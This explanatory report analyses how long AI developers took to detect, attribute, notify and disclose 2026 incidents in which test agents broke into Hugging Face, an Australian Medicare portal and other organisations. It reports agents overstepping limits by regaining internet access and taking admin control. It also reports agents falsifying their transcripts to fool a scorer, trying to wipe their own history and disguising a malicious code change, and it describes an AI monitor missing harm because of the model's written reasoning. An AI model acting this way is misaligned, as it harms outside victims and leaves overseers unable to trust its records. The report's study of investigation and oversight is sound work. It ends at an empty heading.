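# Delay and leakage in internal investigations of safety incidents at AI developers

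## What an incident investigation is, and what counts as delay and leakage

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models and offers them to others. The largest include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When one of a developer's systems causes harm, breaks out of a test or acts against instructions, or when someone accuses its staff or executives of misconduct, the developer usually investigates first because it holds the records and employs most of the people who can read them. This is an internal investigation, even if the company hires advisers and directs their work. In an independent investigation, outsiders reach their own conclusions. Their independence depends on who sets the scope (the questions, dates and systems they may examine), who grants access and who decides whether to publish the findings.

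In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both kinds of inquiry followed. OpenAI wrote a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, wrote a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, begins on 12 May.

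An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the people running it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. A misalignment incident is one in which the system acted against the intentions of its developer or user. Most official definitions of an incident are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that they differ on whether near misses count. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, counts only events that lead to harm, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has the same limit. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

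Most categories of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, involve death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that overstep their limits, concludes that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside the California definition, though it leaves the legal question to a separate analysis. If that reading is right, a developer could spend months investigating something the law does not count as a critical safety incident.

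### Why outsiders seldom see the event

Before release, developers test models with evaluations (sets of tasks that measure what a model can do or how it behaves) and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures). Sidhu and colleagues point out that both mainly catch failures that somebody thought to look for. Some of these tests involve agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent can reach.

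Developers remove protections on purpose for some tests. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that stop its public products from attempting high-risk hacking, because it wanted to estimate the most its models could do. This makes sense as measurement, but it means that a model can be least restrained inside the company, where no customer, journalist or regulator is watching.

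Companies also use models for their own research and engineering before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this internal deployment, could only speculate that such systems might run with fewer safety constraints, because outsiders knew so little about them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the law, because legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system. The Hugging Face incident fits this concern fairly closely, since OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never meant to release. In such a case, according to *Deviant Machines*, the organisation that operates the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing.

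### Technical, security and personnel inquiries

People use the word "investigation" for at least three jobs. One is a technical inquiry into what an AI system did and why. For this, investigators work largely from transcripts, the stored records of each agent's actions, often including the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

In a security response, the team works out who got in, what they reached and how to get them out. It follows practices that computer security teams settled on long before AI agents existed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out these practices for NIST, the US standards agency.

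A personnel inquiry examines whether an employee or executive broke a rule. Its evidence is more likely to be interviews and messages than machine logs, and human resources staff, lawyers or the board run it. Security guidance barely covers these inquiries, though Nelson and colleagues bring in human resources when an employee may have caused an incident deliberately.

One event can lead to several kinds of investigation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened on the affected networks, and separately with METR and Redwood on how the models had behaved. These investigations also finish at different times, so a company can think it is further along than it is. On 5 July, before the intrusion, OpenAI had opened a security incident because agents had overloaded a piece of internal software. The security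 team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software, and testing resumed. The security response looked complete, but by OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with one another and reaching the internet against the rules. The agents regained internet access by 8 July.

### The steps of an investigation

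Nelson and colleagues write that in 2012, when NIST last revised its guidance, most organisations finished with an incident in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The steps below are in their usual order, though in practice they overlap and investigators return to earlier ones.

To detect incidents, developers first run automated classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs, and slower monitors on stored logs. These tools miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Someone then has to decide how much effort a report deserves, an important decision made when the company knows least about the incident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one AI lab where employees report worrying model behaviour through an internal chat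 platform, and staff weigh several factors to decide how intensively to investigate.

Containment means stopping the event from spreading, for example by shutting down runs, cancelling passwords or locking a model away. This can make it harder to find out what happened. An organisation that watches an intruder for a while before shutting them out gathers more evidence, but the intruder may reach further, so Nelson and colleagues ask responders to balance quick recovery against a thorough inquiry. Repairs can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its software in early July, it wiped the messages that agents had left there for one another, although transcripts of the agents' runs may still have held copies.

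Investigators therefore need to preserve records early, in a form that lets them later prove each record's origin and show that nobody altered it. For AI agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases rarely contain these records, partly because a model's written reasoning or a user's browsing history may be sensitive. Sidhu and colleagues would add the organisation's own records of who approved a change and which safeguards people assumed were in place, since governance faults do not appear in a transcript.

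Reconstruction turns the records into a sequence of events. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to sort, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI models did in hours what would usually take days.

Investigators use root-cause analysis to work out why an event happened, as well as what happened. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system (its training and design), in the context (the task, the tools, the information available) and in the agent's own errors of understanding or decision. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were taking a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198, about 22% of the test, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI takes this as evidence that seemingly impossible tasks helped cause the behaviour, alongside other causes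 such as habits of cheating that training had reinforced. A timeline would not have revealed this pattern, because finding it required comparing the message board with the models' past results.

Notification means telling an affected party or a regulator, possibly in private, while disclosure means telling the public. Before disclosure, a company may redact its report, removing details such as personal data or unfixed flaws. It may also withhold material under legal privilege, which lets it keep communications with its lawyers, and some work done for those lawyers, from courts and opposing parties.

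On paper, the last step is to remedy the problem, which can mean undoing the damage, patching software or changing how the company trains its models. Nelson and colleagues want the process to end with an after-action report that records the incident, the response and the lessons. It is uncertain how well any of this works for misaligned models. The operator of the lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* concedes that nobody has evaluated whether its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or lead to effective fixes.

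### Delay as five intervals

An investigation that took three months may have failed in very different ways, or not at all, so it helps to split the time between the event and the last report into five intervals.

| Interval | The clock stops when | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | someone able to act recognises that something is wrong | how closely the company watches its systems |
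| Detection to attribution | investigators establish which system was responsible, and whose | the quality of the logs; contact between the companies affected |
| Attribution to notification | the affected party or a regulator hears of it | management decisions and legal duties |
| Notification to disclosure | the company tells the public | management decisions, legal advice, flaws still open |
| Disclosure to final report | the company publishes a full account with causes | reconstruction, root-cause analysis, review and redaction |

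*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which audits the public record of such incidents, found that events clustered between April and July 2026 and disclosures between July and September. It dates one Australian event to 18 June, the developer's detection of it to 11 August and its disclosure to 24 September. Of the 98 days between event and disclosure, 54 passed before the developer knew there was anything to investigate. Better monitoring might have shortened that period, but faster legal review or a stricter publication deadline would not have. The remaining 44 days span three of the intervals. Nobody could tell from the dates alone whether the developer was still working out what had happened or had already told the affected party and was holding back publication.

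The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Sidhu and colleagues list when an incident begins and ends as an open problem, and note that the European Commission's reporting template asks for start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. The Hugging Face incident might begin with the July break-in or with the first unauthorised message between agents in May. Its detection date is also unclear, because an internal team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who later ran the security response did not grasp its significance. Counting from the first sighting makes monitoring look fast and the later response look slow. The table uses a stricter test and counts an incident as detected only when someone able to act recognises it.

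Attribution needs a separate entry from detection because a company can detect strange activity without knowing what it is part of. Willison (2026) describes an example in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

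### Leaks, discovery and publication by the injured party

A leak is the release of non-public information by someone the company has not authorised to release it, such as an employee who passes an internal report to a journalist. Much of the information that comes out before a company's own account is not a leak in this sense.

An outsider may find the event in public traces, without any insider breaking a confidence. *Deviant Machines* contrasts the incidents that developers choose to publish with an independent record that Transluce, a research organisation, built from public artifacts outside the developers' control.

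The injured party may also publish. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to disclose an attack on its own systems. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, though it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI admitted its part five days later.

The routes can mix, as when a reporter finds public evidence of an incident and then asks an insider to confirm it, but they call for different responses. A company can try to reduce leaks through confidentiality rules or by giving staff a better place to take their concerns, but neither will stop a victim or an outsider who noticed the incident from publishing. Counting all early publicity as leakage also overstates how much the public learns from insiders.

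### The cost of speaking early and the cost of waiting

Early reports are often incomplete, and sometimes wrong. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary and had added two rounds of updates by 29 July. It first referred to a "pre-release model", which readers could take to mean a product about to launch, and clarified a week later that this was a research prototype never intended for the public. OpenAI also first reported that the models broke in to get the test answers. By late August, it had emerged that most of the agents already had the right answer, and that many kept going because they misjudged how the test would be marked. Publishing quickly can also reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers. OpenAI left the name of the vulnerable software out of its first statement because the maker was still working on a patch, and added it in the update of 28 July.

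Waiting to disclose an incident leaves other people exposed. That same update disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and the owners of those services could hardly act until someone told them. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, as saying that policy should above all maximise rapid disclosure. Laseter fears that companies will hide problems if reporting them automatically brings punishment. His colleague Chris Parker, drawing on product recalls, wants both incentives to come forward and credible consequences for firms that fail to act.

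Private notification eases the conflict somewhat, since a company can warn the known victims before it publishes anything, but it does not reach other developers who run similar tests and may have the same weakness. Reporting in stages also helps, as long as the company submits the final report. Under the European Commission's template, the first report needs to give only the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive one.

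## How long investigations have taken, stage by stage

Two of the 2026 cases, both OpenAI's, have enough public dates to fill most of the five intervals. They are the July intrusion at Hugging Face and an agent's June break-in at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic, Google and Meta have admitted that their models also entered real systems, but far fewer dates are available for those cases.

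### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after two days of repairs. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet. The first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. That afternoon an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the agents went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. The last action Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to its reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

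Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its notice of Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so probably on 13 July or soon after, two to five days after the break-in began. By the time of the notice, it had closed the route the attacker used, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. It had also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, though the company did not say so.

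OpenAI read the notice and contacted the injured party on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (Willison's timeline, which follows an OpenAI conference talk, dates this contact to 16 July, but the later and more detailed technical report gives 17 July.) For three more days, OpenAI and the injured party did not know they were working on the same incident.

The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and six days after it ended. A monitoring tool had picked up unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were by then attacking. OpenAI treats those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, so it was partly luck that the investigation started within eight days. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to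 discover the break-in, or might have learned of it from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

On 20 July, credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled linked the two companies' findings. OpenAI's responders had found the credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found that storage account and the OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

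Containment was still going on when OpenAI made that statement. Responders had begun stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, and agents had gained further access in that time. Early the next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. They then found another version of the model in use and shut it down on 29 July, eight days after the first public statement.

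Hugging Face and OpenAI released their full accounts in stages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates Hugging Face's technical reconstruction to 27 July. The reconstruction was 23 pages long, according to Fortune (2026), and covered about 17,600 actions. OpenAI added to its first statement on 28 and 29 July, gave its talk at the Black Hat security conference, and published its technical report on 26 August.

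Counting from 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover its part in the attack, 10 to tell the public and 46 to publish a full report. Hugging Face took 11 days to get from first notice to a detailed reconstruction, while OpenAI took 36. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its investigation had more to cover. Hugging Face had to establish what an intruder had done, and had OpenAI's help. OpenAI also had to explain why its models had behaved that way, which meant reviewing weeks of training as well as the evaluation.

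All of these figures depend on the starting date. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, when the agents were still moving through other companies' systems. The incident was discovered 11 days later, and the full report came 48 days after that same start date. If the incident began with the first unauthorised message between agents on 12 May, the figures become 69 and 106 days. The break-in at Hugging Face is the better starting point for measuring how long an injured outsider waited, and the May message is better for judging how well OpenAI was monitoring its own agents.

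### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was responding to a request for public information about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When the normal route failed, the agent got into non-public parts of a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company told Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the material the agent had seen included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

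Nobody noticed the breach at the time. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese later said the government's inquiry would examine why its own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The best source for the dates is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. It puts the access at around 4 to 5 am Australian Eastern time on 19 June, and shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. Detection took slightly less time if the team found the activity before writing it up.

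For most of those 54 days, OpenAI had not started looking. It found the access during a review of older activity, which it started after the Hugging Face incident and which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review almost certainly did not begin before 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its part in that attack, so at least 31 days passed before the search started and the search took at most 23. TechRadar dates the discovery of the access to mid-August in one passage and to July in another, but August fits the tabled documents better.

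The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew from its own records which system was responsible, and it knew whose portal the agent had entered. On 1 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not raise the matter. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, gives that date but does not establish whether Altman knew of the incident by then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post, summarises OpenAI's later statement. In it, the company said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed the affected parties much earlier.

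The email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from the access to this notification, using the dates that Albanese gave, but those dates mix two time zones. The access is dated 18 June, US time, and the email 10 September, Australian time. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days. The difference hardly matters for judging OpenAI, but it explains why careful accounts of the case disagree by a day.

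OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, which agency staff checked once a day. They saw the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. If notification requires that somebody hears of the incident, it took place on 11 September, although the agency was responsible for most of the extra day.

The Australian government then took two weeks to tell the public. Services Australia's security team started checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. It reported the incident that same day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked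 OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered a briefing. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

OpenAI was not responsible for those last 14 days. The tabled messages show that government staff worried the company might announce the incident before the government was ready. Albanese was right that OpenAI took far too long, but the government also used up some of the time in which it might have warned others.

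More details also emerged after the announcement. Marles said at first that the agents' contacts with three other Australian government sites appeared entirely normal and had involved only public information. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve aggregate survey results and settings. It then added a fifth service, a New South Wales database of past fires, from which a model had inferred technical details that were not meant to be public. Some of the affected bodies may therefore have waited longer than Services Australia to be told.

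### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed three breaches on 30 July, from misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. The exact day in April is not given, so the earliest breach could have happened 91 to 120 days before disclosure. Even the lower figure is about nine times the 10 days OpenAI took in the Hugging Face case. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's delay came before detection and how much came after, so we cannot tell from the dates whether better monitoring or quicker decisions would have shortened it.

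Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, after an announcement of three (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The fourth case could be a new event or an old one found by a continuing search, so it does not by itself mean that the first account was careless.

Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during tests in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The article describes Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a case this year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If that list is chronological, Google's admission came after Anthropic's on 30 July, and therefore at least 60 days after Gemini entered the systems. The article gives no dates for Meta's incident or admission.

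### The intervals compared

The figures in brackets are days since the previous stage, unless the table states otherwise. "Unknown" means that the date cannot be established from the accounts cited above. The Medicare row uses Australian dates.

| Case | Event | Detected | Attributed | Affected party told | Developer or government tells the public | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July (8) | 20 July (1) | 20 July (0) | 21 July (1) | 26 August (36) |
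| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August (54) | by 12 August (0) | 10 September (29) | 24 September (14) | unknown |
| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | unknown | unknown | unknown | 30 July (91 to 120 after an event in April) | unknown |
| Anthropic, fourth case | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | September | unknown |
| Google, Gemini | May | unknown | unknown | unknown | after 30 July, by late September | unknown |
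| Meta | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | by late September | unknown |

Detection was the longest stage before publication in both of OpenAI's cases. It took eight of the 10 days between the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's statement, and 54 of the 97 days in the Australian Medicare case, the longest detection time of any case here. OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack through an attack on its own systems, and the Medicare incident through the Hugging Face case. Neither discovery came from a monitor that recognised an agent entering another organisation's system as it happened.

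Hugging Face was running automated analysis of its security records and was the first to notice its intruder, within days. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare agent, which read some files and wrote one small test file. The Hugging Face attack was presumably easier for an outsider to catch because it involved thousands of actions and spread across several clusters. For quieter intrusions, the developer may be the only party with a realistic chance of finding out, and the delay will depend on whether the developer searches its own records.

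The gap in notification is just as wide. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took 29 days to tell Services Australia, which is a long time for a five-paragraph warning. An unflattering explanation is that Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet for long, while nobody in Australia knew there was anything to ask about. But OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to cancel live credentials, so the two companies were already talking. The harm at Hugging Face was also far greater, and by August OpenAI's staff were sorting through a very large number of old runs. Two cases are too few to show which of these explains the difference.

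In the Hugging Face case, 36 of the 46 days passed between OpenAI telling the public and the full report. That delay probably did less harm than the earlier ones, because Hugging Face already knew what had happened and OpenAI released its main corrections in July. The people who had to wait until 26 August were mostly those who needed to know the causes, such as other developers running similar tests.

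Among the cases with a known month, the attack on Hugging Face happened last but was the first that a developer admitted. Anthropic's earliest breaches, Google's, and the Medicare access all happened before it and surfaced afterwards. The Medicare access surfaced later because of OpenAI's own review. The attack may also have prompted Anthropic and Google to look back through their records, but the dates alone cannot confirm this.

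### Why the true distribution is unknown

Every interval in the table comes from an incident that became public. An undetected incident leaves no dates except in logs, and if a company detects an incident but doesn't disclose it, only the company has the dates. The table therefore cannot show how long a typical investigation takes, or even whether it takes more or less time than those listed.

Some of the missing cases probably have long delays. An incident enters the public record only when somebody discloses it, so the record always lacks recent events with long delays. Statisticians call this right truncation. Two OpenAI cases have a full set of dates up to disclosure. On 1 September 2026, only one of them was public, with a delay of 10 days from event to disclosure. On 24 September both were public, and the average delay was about 54 days. The average rose because an event from June had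 been disclosed, not because OpenAI had become slower. If another agent had broken into another portal on the same June morning, and the developer took 200 days to disclose it, the public would first hear of it in January 2027.

Other investigations are probably quick, but a developer that catches an agent within the hour, stops the run and finds no harm outside the company has little reason to publish anything. Longer internal incidents can also go unpublished. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of a piece of OpenAI's internal software, and responders recognised the compromise nine days later, on 5 July. The public learned of this as background to the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack the incident might never have been counted.

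Companies have also confirmed some incidents without dating them. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI mentioned a few accounts on outside services that its models had entered during other evaluations, separate from the four linked to Hugging Face, but did not name the services or say when this had happened. It also said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had apparently not yet found the Medicare access, which had taken place 40 days earlier. The statement was compatible with that access, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the search was nearly over.

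The dated cases are also not independent, since OpenAI would probably not have found the Medicare access in August without the Hugging Face attack in July. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Each old incident a developer finds in its records raises its average detection time, so a thorough search makes the developer look slow. A developer that never searches has fewer known incidents and a shorter average, and outsiders cannot tell it from one whose agents did nothing wrong.

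## Why reconstructing what AI agents did takes weeks

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best public evidence of why a full account of the Hugging Face attack took weeks. METR and Redwood released this outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They substantially revised their draft after each return visit, as they got better records or more time with the old ones.

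### More records than people could read

The agents had turned part of OpenAI's internal software store into a message board. On 20 July OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from it. About 1.2 million of these were the agents' posts, most of which were fragments of larger files. After piecing the fragments together, Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

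Agents wrote to each other in shorthand, so to understand a message the investigators often had to find the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read it. They still made mistakes. For example, they thought one recurring label was a phase in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a chunk of text, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that length, reading them once would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

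OpenAI also had to identify the relevant transcripts. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

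The investigators proposed a broader set of transcripts on 3 August, but OpenAI said it would need substantial extra time to assemble one, so they continued with what they had. When they returned on 15 August, they had nearly 1,200 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for runs that mentioned the message board. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to an agent. They learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some of their own records, so a report based on the first 285 transcripts would have come out sooner but missed this.

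### What the defects rule out

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. About 1,200 agents were copying one another's methods, and an investigator cannot tell which agent started a method and which ones copied it without knowing the order of their actions. OpenAI said it could not restore the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from points where the time happened to appear in a transcript, for instance in a reply from a website. They tested this approach by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

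That check somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because most of the known times are close together. Where clock readings were sparse, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. This uncertainty affects at least one finding. Wijk and colleagues describe how one agent showed the others a way to falsify records, but at least three agents seem to have done so earlier without others adopting their methods. The investigators suggest that either those agents advertised their work badly or the reconstructed times are wrong.

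Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some lost a stretch when the agent's virtual computer reset itself, and others ended before the agent did. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The missing activity is unlikely to change the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but it makes it much harder to establish that something never happened. For example, some agents tried to trigger resets to wipe their recent history, and a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it worked. The investigators are fairly confident that none succeeded by 13 July, because the agents had failed so often. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which was one reason the attack faded, and the investigators could not explain why they stopped.

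The most awkward defect is that some entries are false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command or result differs from what really ran. The true number is higher, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer of their hacking test, not people. Even so, an investigator can no longer treat a line in a transcript as proof that the agent took that action, or a harmless line as proof that it did nothing worse. Wijk and colleagues argue that falsifying records without leaving a trace would take much more skill than these crude trials show, and that they would expect to see attempts of middling quality as well. This is reasonable but weak on its own, because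 it relies on finding no such attempts in records that agents had tampered with, using a search that had already missed known cases.

OpenAI's copy of the message board may also be incomplete. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion would have been easiest.

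### AI readers and their errors

Since nobody could read all this in a month, the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. This work used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. OpenAI raised the processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had blocked analysis of hacking records.

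The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to read. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, and did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of these searches. AI had made the first reading possible, but people still had to check the results, and checking had not become much faster.

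Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice. They think a sensible person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

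Anthropic measured a similar effect in a September assessment of its own incidents. During one test, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran an AI monitor over the transcript, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the company removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Written reasoning is often the best clue to what a model was doing, but it can also cause an AI monitor to miss the harm.

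Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators found no instance of it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed, and they point out that the same model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. This matters most for negative findings, because a person can check an incriminating passage by reading it, but nobody can check all the passages the model passed over. The reassuring conclusion that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol having looked for such reasoning and reported it honestly. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, which supports the conclusion a little. Repeating the search with another developer's model could test this further, but OpenAI would have to let a rival's system process confidential transcripts.

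### Searching old logs

The Hugging Face investigators knew which week to examine, but after OpenAI's announcement other developers had to ask whether anything similar had happened unnoticed in their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the model could have reached the internet. By the next day, the search had found three incidents. On 27 July, Anthropic told the organisations it had broken into, except one that it still had not reached when it published on 30 July. The earliest incident happened in April, so nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic started looking.

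The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. To publish quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

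The OpenAI review that found the Medicare access covered billions of past runs. If its first filter kept the same share as Anthropic's, about 1.9%, every billion runs would leave 19 million to read more closely. Reading that many takes time even with a machine, and people still have to check the runs it flags.

A company can truthfully report that its search "found no further incidents" even if the search missed some. Suppose the company's logs hold four incidents, and its search has a 75% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The other 68% of the time, the company would report that it had found nothing further while at least one victim remained uninformed. If the logs held only one incident, the search would find nothing a quarter of the time.

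A second search with the same catch rate would cut the chance of missing any given incident from one in four to one in 16, and the chance that the two searches together find all four would rise to about 77%. These figures hold only if the second search doesn't tend to miss the same incidents as the first. Anthropic's first search did not include the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Even a more careful search of the same 141,006 runs would have missed it again, so widening the search was the right correction.

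The 75% figure comes from Anthropic's first search, which found three of the four incidents now known. It is probably too high, because any incident that both searches missed is not counted. The second search found all four again, which is some evidence that it is more thorough, but a search that catches only 75% of incidents would find all four about a third of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. The first filter also looked for signs of internet access. An agent that attacked only the company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might not have left any.

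### Telling intent from error

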